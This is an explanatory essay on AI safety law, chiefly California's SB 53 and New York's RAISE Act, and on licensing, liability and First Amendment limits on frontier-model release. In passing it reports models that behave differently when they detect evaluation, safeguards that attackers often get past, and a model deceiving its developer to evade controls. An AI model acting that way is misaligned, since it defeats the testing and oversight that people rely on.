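# Whether governments can set safety rules for AI while leaving developers free to release what they build

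## What it means for a safety rule to bind a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company trains it, at great expense, on a very broad body of data, and people use it for anything from writing software to drafting contracts. Governments have begun to write safety rules for the companies that build such models. California and New York, the first two American states to do so, let the companies decide when to release a model. Such rules can still bind a developer, or they can have very little effect.

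The findings that open California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, list legislators' worries about AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which means a model evading the people who built it or use it. Hacking is the least speculative of these, since one AI agent finished in the top 5% of entrants at a large hacking contest in 2025, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Developers build in safeguards against misuse, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past them about half the time, given ten attempts.

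The California findings also list benefits the legislators did not want to lose, including advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. An unreleased model delivers none of these. Third Way, an American think tank, wants strict and enforceable guardrails but warns that punitive oversight would send innovation elsewhere and hand momentum to China.

### Which models count

LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a class of products without a way to tell which products belong to it. The phrase "most capable" does little to provide one, so California defines the class by computing power. A broadly trained, general-purpose model becomes a frontier model once its developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train it, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer with more than $500 million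 in revenue in the previous year counts as "large" and carries most of the duties. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026) lists the same two thresholds for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, keeps the 10^26 figure but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer under the bill has taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This definition would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells too little to meet the states' revenue test.

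A computing-power threshold is a proxy for danger, and it becomes outdated. The Center for Data Innovation argues against regulating every model above an old threshold and wants a definition that follows capability. Federal officials took that approach in 2026. The description that the Center for American Progress quotes covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. A capability definition makes it harder for developers to predict whether a rule will apply, because they can estimate the number of operations before training starts but learn what a model can do only by building and testing it.

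### Forms of release, and which ones a developer can take back

Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. California's law uses the word "deploy" and excludes access that a developer gives mainly so that an outsider can develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to an independent tester therefore does not count as release, and neither does the company's own use. New York's legislature originally defined "deploy" more broadly. The RAISE Act as it passed in June 2025, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, also included the developer's own use, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

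Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For the law, three forms of release do most of the work:

- **Chosen customers.** Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners through a programme named Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).
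- **A public online service.** People reach the model through a website, or through an interface that other companies' software can call.
- **Downloadable weights.** The developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Such a model is "open-weight", which is less than fully open: *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves that term for cases where the developer also publishes the source code, the training data and the rest.

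A developer can undo a release as long as the weights stay on machines it controls. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that with hosted access, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption if a problem turns up. The developer can also monitor how people use the model and cut off individual users, an approach called "structured access" that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Shevlane. But withdrawing the model doesn't take back what it has already produced, so an attacker keeps any code the model wrote for them.

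Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that open-weight models "cannot be contained" after release, and that other people can retrain them to get round the safeguards. The form of release therefore determines how much a later government order can achieve. When the US government used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access, the models ran as a service that could be switched off. An order to withdraw files that thousands of people had already downloaded would have achieved much less.

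This is a reason to release a model in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes a process in which the developer offers hosted access first, looks for dangerous features, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that they pose minimal risk. The FRONTIER Act's definitions similarly list the release of a model's weights among the changes that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the model itself is unchanged.

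### Two meanings of "free to release"

A developer might be free to release a model in two senses. It has freedom from permission if it doesn't need anyone's approval, and freedom from consequences if nobody can fine it, sue it or order it to stop because of what it released. A newspaper in a country without censorship has only the first, because it can still be sued for libel.

The clearest example of a safety rule that binds a release is a clause that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which forbade large developers to deploy any frontier model that carried an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

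The rule would have banned the release of some models, but it would not have required developers to get approval before a release. A company could have tested its model, decided that the risk was reasonable, published its safety protocol and released the model the same afternoon. If the state's attorney general disagreed, the attorney general would have had to go to court to seek an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The company could have been penalized even if nobody had yet been harmed, because the violation lay in creating an unreasonable risk.

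A company can release a model on its own judgement unless the state persuades a judge to block it, so a developer with good reason to trust its model faces no delay. Once a judge has granted an injunction, the company is no longer free in any useful sense to release that particular model.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) classified this clause as "strict liability". The label is loose, because lawyers normally use it for a duty to pay for harm regardless of how careful one has been, but it does identify the clause as a rule about consequences. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed to drop the clause. The penalties also fell, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

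The final New York law resembles a licensing requirement but isn't one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but nothing about whether any model is safe. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. Because a developer can meet this condition by itself, by filling in a form and paying, it remains largely free to release models without permission. It would lose that freedom if the condition required someone else's approval.

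### Three questions to ask of any rule

A rule binds a developer when breaking it leaves the developer worse off than obeying it. Whether a rule does this depends partly on who judges compliance, what happens to a developer who fails, and whether the developer can sell the model in the meantime.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes three similar questions from the buyer's side: who checked the system, who could have said no, and who owns the outcome. It argues that a hospital or a bank can adopt AI only as fast as it can defend the decision afterwards, so good answers would speed up sales. That may be so, but the argument leaves out timing, which matters a great deal in a market where new models replace old ones within months. A two-year lawsuit will end after the model has earned most of what it ever will, and a six-month review could take up most of the time the model has to earn it.

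The size of the penalty matters for the same reason. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### From promise to licence

The mechanisms below run from the one that limits release least to the one that limits it most.

| Mechanism | Who judges | If the developer fails | Sale in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The developer | Loss of trust, usually no legal penalty | Yes |
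| Duty to disclose | The developer writes the documents; an authority can take it to court over them | A fine | Yes |
| Duty to test | The developer or an independent evaluator runs the tests; an authority checks that they took place | A fine for skipping them | Yes, after the tests |
| Power to block | The developer at first, then an authority that can overrule it | An order to stop or withdraw the release | Yes, until the order |
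| Licensing | The authority | No lawful release | No |

This ranking is by restrictiveness, and a more restrictive rule is not necessarily safer. A licence based on poor tests gives very little protection even though it restricts developers heavily. Good tests are also hard to find. According to the press release that AAP carried, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each.

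A voluntary promise can also turn out to be binding in practice. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let the US government review its models before release, under an executive order that made such review voluntary (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this clause the most important one. By October, however, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. Where such an arrangement belongs in the table depends on what happens to a company that declines review, which can't be determined from the order's text.

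A duty to disclose gives the state a way to hold companies to promises they were already making. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its written plan for finding and handling severe risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at the time of a release. But the company still writes the plan, and Gluck notes that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test.

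President Biden's 2023 executive order went a little further. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite it as a case in which developers had to report certain test results to the government, but no approval depended on those results. When a rule requires only reporting, a developer with an alarming result has complied once it reports that result. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

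When a government has the power to block a release, the release goes ahead unless an official acts, whereas under licensing it waits until an official approves it. An overworked or underfunded agency therefore tends to let releases through under a power to block and to delay them under licensing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to examine developers from the outset. It also wants an emergency power to intervene, subject to prompt court review, when existing standards have not kept up with an imminent threat.

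The strictest arrangement is the one the US Food and Drug Administration applies to new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell call it "approval regulation", in which the regulator makes a firm run tests and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. They stress that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more, and because the regulator needs the results for its decision, it takes an interest in how the firm produced them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds the American regulators of aviation and nuclear power as possible models for AI. American carmakers instead work under self-certification, in which they declare that their cars meet binding standards and sell them without prior approval.

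Safety rules can apply before a model is released or even trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes requirements that would tighten in stages. Companies would first have to notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment for it, and eventually get approval before starting.

### Liability, which comes after the harm

The table has no row for liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, because liability does not hold up a release. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates the difference in timing with a restaurant. An inspector checks its compliance with the fire code whether or not there has been a fire, while a court considers whether the owner was negligent only after a fire has occurred.

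The prospect of that court case can still change what the owner does today. In Shavell's example, a sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire would do $100,000 of harm. Without sprinklers, the owner faces an expected bill of $4,000. With them, the expected bill falls to $1,000, for a total of $3,000 including the sprinklers, so the owner installs them without an inspector's visit. A developer deciding whether to spend another month on safeguards could make the same kind of calculation.

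The calculation works only if the owner expects a lawsuit and has the $100,000. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) included among the factors that decide between liability and regulation the chance that an injurer cannot pay in full and the chance that they are never sued. Both look like problems for the disasters that SB 53 describes, which start at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

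Liability and permission can also apply to the same release. Shavell argued in 2012 that people should still be able to sue a firm for negligence after it has satisfied its regulator, because courts can examine more aspects of its conduct than an inspector can. On that view, a developer might wait months for a licence and still have to pay damages for harm the model later caused.

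## The freedom to release: its legal protection and the arguments for it

In the United States and Britain, no general law makes a developer ask permission before it releases a model. Some uses need approval, such as software that diagnoses disease, but a developer can release a general-purpose model as soon as it thinks the model is ready. This freedom doesn't depend on a statute, because in both countries people may do what the law doesn't forbid.

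The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models before release. Developers give it early access voluntarily, and according to *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* they do so because they find the tests useful. Parliament could make the tests compulsory. British judges can declare that an Act breaches the right to free expression, but they can't strike it down.

American judges can strike down laws that violate the Constitution, so whether the Constitution protects releasing a model matters much more in the United States than in countries where judges lack that power. The question became a practical one in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. The order covered only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but the company switched the models off for everyone to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a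 frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. Congress, however, had passed no law requiring a license.

### Prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens. A libel judgment against a newspaper isn't one, because it comes after publication. Judges distrust prior restraints more than any other limit on speech and presume them unconstitutional.

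Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, separate classic prior restraints from administrative ones. A classic prior restraint forbids a particular publication. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court refused to block publication. To win such a case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 it persuaded a district judge to block an article in The Progressive, a magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

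An administrative prior restraint requires speakers to get a licence before they speak. It can survive if it meets the conditions the Supreme Court set in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor, rather than the speaker, must also go to court and prove the case for suppression, though judges disagree about whether this last rule applies to every licence.

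So a licence for AI models could be lawful even if a model counts as speech. A slow or open-ended one probably couldn't.

### How computer code came to count as speech

The nearest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it treated posting it online as export. Daniel Bernstein had written a short encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. When he wanted to publish it, the State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it.

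Bernstein sued and won in the Ninth Circuit. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is expression when cryptographers use it to share ideas. They struck down the licensing rules for lacking safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants who were refused could not go to court. The majority did not say that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who want encryption software want to encrypt something and don't care what the code expresses.

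*Bernstein* is weak authority for treating code as speech, though people often cite it as the case that established this. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials had told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but that an electronic copy might need a licence. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, which programmers read much as musicians read a score. They added that courts should still consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were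 "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

Treating code as speech does not give its release much protection, judging by the Second Circuit's decision in *Universal v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs so that people can copy them, and film studios obtained an injunction. The judges agreed that code can be speech but upheld the injunction. They reasoned that code, unlike a recipe that a cook must read and follow, can do its work at the click of a mouse, and that perfect copies can spread worldwide soon afterwards. The trial judge, whom they quoted at length, thought it rational to assume that people will use such a program once it is released.

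The newest ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), requires more of those who claim First Amendment protection for code. A company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns had challenged a law against giving them to unlicensed people in New Jersey. The judges said that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because its complaint hadn't explained what its files express. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the decision as partly good news for technology companies, because it left room to protect code that judges find expressive enough.

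The Third Circuit declined to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) then petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. In September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If the Court takes the case, its answer will matter to AI developers too.

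### Whether a model is speech

A frontier model includes some ordinary source code, which engineers write and discuss, and which *Junger* would protect. The weights, which are the valuable part, are harder to fit into the precedents. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 by scholars who disagreed about whether AI safety bills were good policy, argues against protecting weights. A training process produces them, and no human writes them or can read them. A law that restricts weights because of what they enable people to do therefore restricts a tool, and judges have upheld such restrictions even on source code.

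Mark and Scher also conclude that weights are probably unprotected, but part of their reasoning is weak. They compare weights to object code and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code. In fact, the judges expressly left that question open, and the *Corley* judges noted that experienced programmers can read object code. The better argument is that nobody reads weights to learn what another person thinks.

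A 2024 comment from civil-society groups and academics, which another Lawfare essay discusses, warned, however, that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue. Researchers learn from studying weights, so a scientist who publishes a small model for colleagues to examine can fairly claim to be doing what Bernstein did. A company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights secret has a much weaker claim, because it communicates nothing through weights that it won't show anybody.

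Such a company would have a stronger argument if it relied on what the model writes. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies first on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, whose authors may have had no First Amendment rights, so the lack of a human author does not necessarily defeat the claim. By contrast, the 2024 *Lawfare* essay argues that a chatbot can discuss the mating habits of the western corn rootworm without conveying any view held by its maker or user. On that view, the First Amendment protects a model only as it protects other tools for expression, which receive less protection than speech itself.

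Barthold's other argument comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited social media companies' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's speech is expressive. Barthold applies this to AI developers, who select training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it should refuse to do. If those are editorial choices, a law requiring certain refusals begins to look like a government telling an editor what to cut.

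*Moody* may not extend that far. The majority did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a human has made any expressive choice when a company leaves the judgement to an AI. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to consider chatbot output was "not prepared" to call it speech, and that the parties settled. The editorial argument also has much more force against some safety rules, such as an order to change a model's political opinions, than against others, such as a rule that a model must not help users build a pathogen.

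### Whether a licence would survive

If a court decided that a model was speech, it would next have to decide whether the rule targeted what the model says. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a closely tailored rule. Mark and Scher think that safety tests could fall into either category, because testers usually judge a language model by reading what it writes.

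They expect a well-drafted licence to survive both. For strict scrutiny, they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. By analogy, it might not have to wait for an AI-assisted biological attack before restricting a model that could help with one.

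The analogy is imperfect because the ban in *Holder* covered help given to listed groups, which the justices distinguished from independent advocacy. A developer that publishes weights for everybody is not working with anyone in particular. *Junger*'s requirement that harms be real would also make some safety rules easier to defend than others. Hacking would be the easiest risk to prove, since AI agents already do well in hacking contests, and loss of control would be the hardest.

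Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment safeguards, whether or not weights are speech. That seems right, and the safeguards would sacrifice little, since clear standards and quick decisions are worth having anyway. The June order against Anthropic strengthens the case because it relied on export controls, the same kind of powers that Bernstein and Junger challenged. Mark and Scher also expect that a licensing agency would need new legislation, because courts want clear authority from Congress before an agency takes on a question this large.

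None of this helps a developer that won't sue. OpenAI held back the general launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and when a company agrees to a request, there is no dispute for a court to rule on. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, has called for First Amendment lawsuits over frontier AI and asked who besides the labs would have standing to bring them.

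Suing late is risky too. xAI asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that "nudify" photographs of people. In September 2026 the judge refused, finding that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objected that the ruling counted a delay of almost three months against the company, and so treated the loss of a constitutional right as less serious with time. The case is now before the Eighth Circuit. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects it may settle what an AI company must have known before a state can hold it liable.

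Even the lightest safety rules, which leave the release date to the developer, are open to constitutional challenge. A duty to disclose, for example, compels a company to speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) identify California as an early test of how far a state may go in requiring disclosure.

### Delay withholds benefits

A constitutional right to release would not settle whether free release is good policy. The best-known policy argument for it is "permissionless innovation", the title of a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. The argument is that nobody, including the inventor, knows what a new technology is good for until people use it, so an official who reviews a product in advance will underrate its benefits. Delay also hurts people who are hard to identify because they never learn what they missed, a familiar problem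 in drug approval. Most harms, on this view, appear on a small scale first, and courts, competitors and engineers can correct them. Thierer therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop an invention, except where there is a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

GPT-5.6 provides one crude measure of the loss from a delayed release. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI began its limited preview on 26 June 2026, and Axios reported on 8 July, twelve days later, that the administration had approved a broad launch. A count of twelve days overstates the loss, since selected partners had the model throughout and everyone else still had the older ones. It also leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on the review.

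The worse the disaster a review might prevent, the less the review has to reduce its probability to justify the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model adds $10 million of value a day over what people can already use, so a twelve-day delay costs $120 million. If the worst plausible outcome is a $1 billion disaster, the review has to cut its probability by 12 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of any review. If the worst plausible outcome is a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.12 points is enough.

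The argument depends most here on the premise that harms can be corrected, and critics attack that premise. Mark and Scher point out that governments have tended to regulate after catastrophes. The United States, for example, created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that society would get the same chance to learn from an AI catastrophe. Their worry is about systems smarter than people, but the problem also arises with more ordinary models, because a developer can't take back weights once it has published them. Thierer's presumption looks reasonable for a hosted model that its developer can patch or switch off. But the argument for irrevocably releasing a model that might help to make a weapon has to rest on evidence that it can't do so, and somebody must gather that evidence before the release. His own exception seems to allow for that.

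### Approval rules can protect incumbents

The capture argument is that rules can favour established companies over their rivals. A licence application needs lawyers, testers and paperwork, and much of that cost is the same for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million, so small developers may give up where large ones can absorb it. Regulators also know less about the technology than the companies do, so they rely on those companies for advice, and the companies have an incentive to recommend rules that they already meet and their rivals don't.

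Arguments for the freedom to release usually use open-weight models as their example. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that these models increase competition, so a rule that keeps them off the market would protect the firms that sell closed ones. Law professor Nita Farahany, summarizing a researcher named Ho, notes that restrictions on open weights might have suited OpenAI, which had gone years without releasing an open-weight language model. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) sees the latest fight as more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what it can do.

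A rule's benefit to a company doesn't prove that the company wrote it. Large developers have opposed safety rules as well as asked for them. OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required precautions against catastrophic harm, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators can also exempt small firms. California's $500 million revenue threshold puts most of the state's duties on the incumbents, which gives startups below it an advantage. Small firms most need an exemption from licensing, but exempting them there would leave a large gap, because a small company can also build a dangerous model.

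The capture argument is stronger when it focuses on officials' discretion. In the 1990s, software vendors told the National Research Council that they were at the mercy of export officials and had good reason to keep their complaints to themselves, a finding that the Ninth Circuit cited in *Bernstein*. Nobody could predict what the officials would decide. Such a system favors companies with friends in the administration, whatever their size. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals would remove much of that advantage, but an informal request to delay a launch comes with none of these safeguards.

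### Making society harder to hurt

Advocates of resilience argue that governments should worry less about stopping models and more about limiting the damage that anyone can do with them. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They think AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and want institutional reform. But they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI's effects are felt.

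The case for free release depends on two further claims. The first is that holding a model back only works while nobody else has an equivalent. On 16 July 2026, eight days after the reported approval of GPT-5.6, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, and no American reviewer had any say in the release. Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that has spread around the world. The second claim is that defences at the point of attack, such as patching a hospital's software, work whichever model the attacker used. If both claims hold, a government with limited money and attention should spend them on such defences rather than on restricting releases.

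Critics doubt there will be enough time. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens suggests that people like Narayanan and Kapoor's picture because they want it to be true, and insists that work on governance and alignment is urgent. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks is also little comfort if attackers, who don't need a procurement committee's approval, adopt it quickly.

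The harder problem for the argument is that resilience takes time to build, and delaying a release can provide some of that time. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners first, and a restricted release like this lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to look for them. How long the head start should last depends on how soon someone else will release an equivalent model and how quickly defenders can make use of the extra time. Patching software may take weeks, but vaccines and better ventilation take much longer, so a short delay would help much less against a biological attack.

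## State laws that require published safety plans but no permission

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act begin to apply in January 2027. Under all three, the developer still decides when to release a model.

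The laws matter beyond those three states. Lawmakers estimate that the states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported when Illinois's governor signed the newest law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in those states as elsewhere.

### What SB 53 requires

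The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, to write a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it reviews those safeguards before deciding on a release. The framework must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must publish the framework, comply with it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

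A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. A smaller company's report needs little beyond basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can publish the report at the same time as the model, so outsiders have no chance to object before the release. It can also redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if it explains the redactions in general terms and keeps the full text for five years.

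After the release, the developer must report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only incident that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

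Employees are another source of information. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger, and a large developer must run an anonymous internal channel. Covered employees are those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of lawbreaking. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

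Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, which can't exceed $1 million per violation.

### A standard that the developer writes

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and that its safeguards fail too often. SB 53 does not itself forbid the company to release it. If the company's framework promises not to release such a model, releasing it is a violation and the attorney general can sue. If the framework promises only that senior executives will weigh the risks against the benefits, they can do so and still release the model. The company must still publish a summary of what it found, and it may not make materially false statements about the risk, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

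Legislators chose this design knowingly. A California State Assembly committee analysis of a July 2025 draft explained that the bill set no specific standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) set out the case for this design in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work. The state therefore trusts developers to design their own practices and checks their claims about them.

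But a developer takes on more legal risk by making specific promises. The attorney general can more easily check a promise to hold back any model until two outside teams have failed to break its safeguards than a promise of "appropriate safeguards." A company can also loosen its framework shortly before a release that would have violated it, and the public may not see the new version until after the model is out.

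GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated as "high" in cybersecurity capability. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required at that level, and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods. Unless the attorney general takes such a dispute to court, the company decides what its own framework means.

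### The ban on unsafe releases, and how both states dropped it

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban would have set a minimum for the safety standards that companies write for themselves, because a company that followed a weak plan exactly could still have broken the law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the bill's other main duties as safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly.

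The bill met heavy opposition from industry, and eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized ones turned out to be just as dangerous. That can't have been his only objection, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models.

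Wiener also wrote SB 53, which leaves out the ban. An earlier draft still required annual audits by independent third parties, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The final text only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, which could be to use very few. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

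Much the same happened in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the ban, because "unreasonable risk" gives engineers no clear limit, and companies would have had to learn what it meant through lawsuits. But the amendments removed the standard when they should have made it more precise. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the industry.

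### New York and Illinois compared with California

Much of the final text of New York's law comes from California's. According to Davis Polk's (2026) summary, large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework. As in California, developers write the framework themselves.

The most important difference between the New York and California laws could be the regulator. New York gave its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make and enforce rules, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives documents. If the New York department decides that frameworks are too vague, it may be able to require more detail by regulation, without new legislation. Until it tries, nobody will know how far it can go before a developer challenges it in court.

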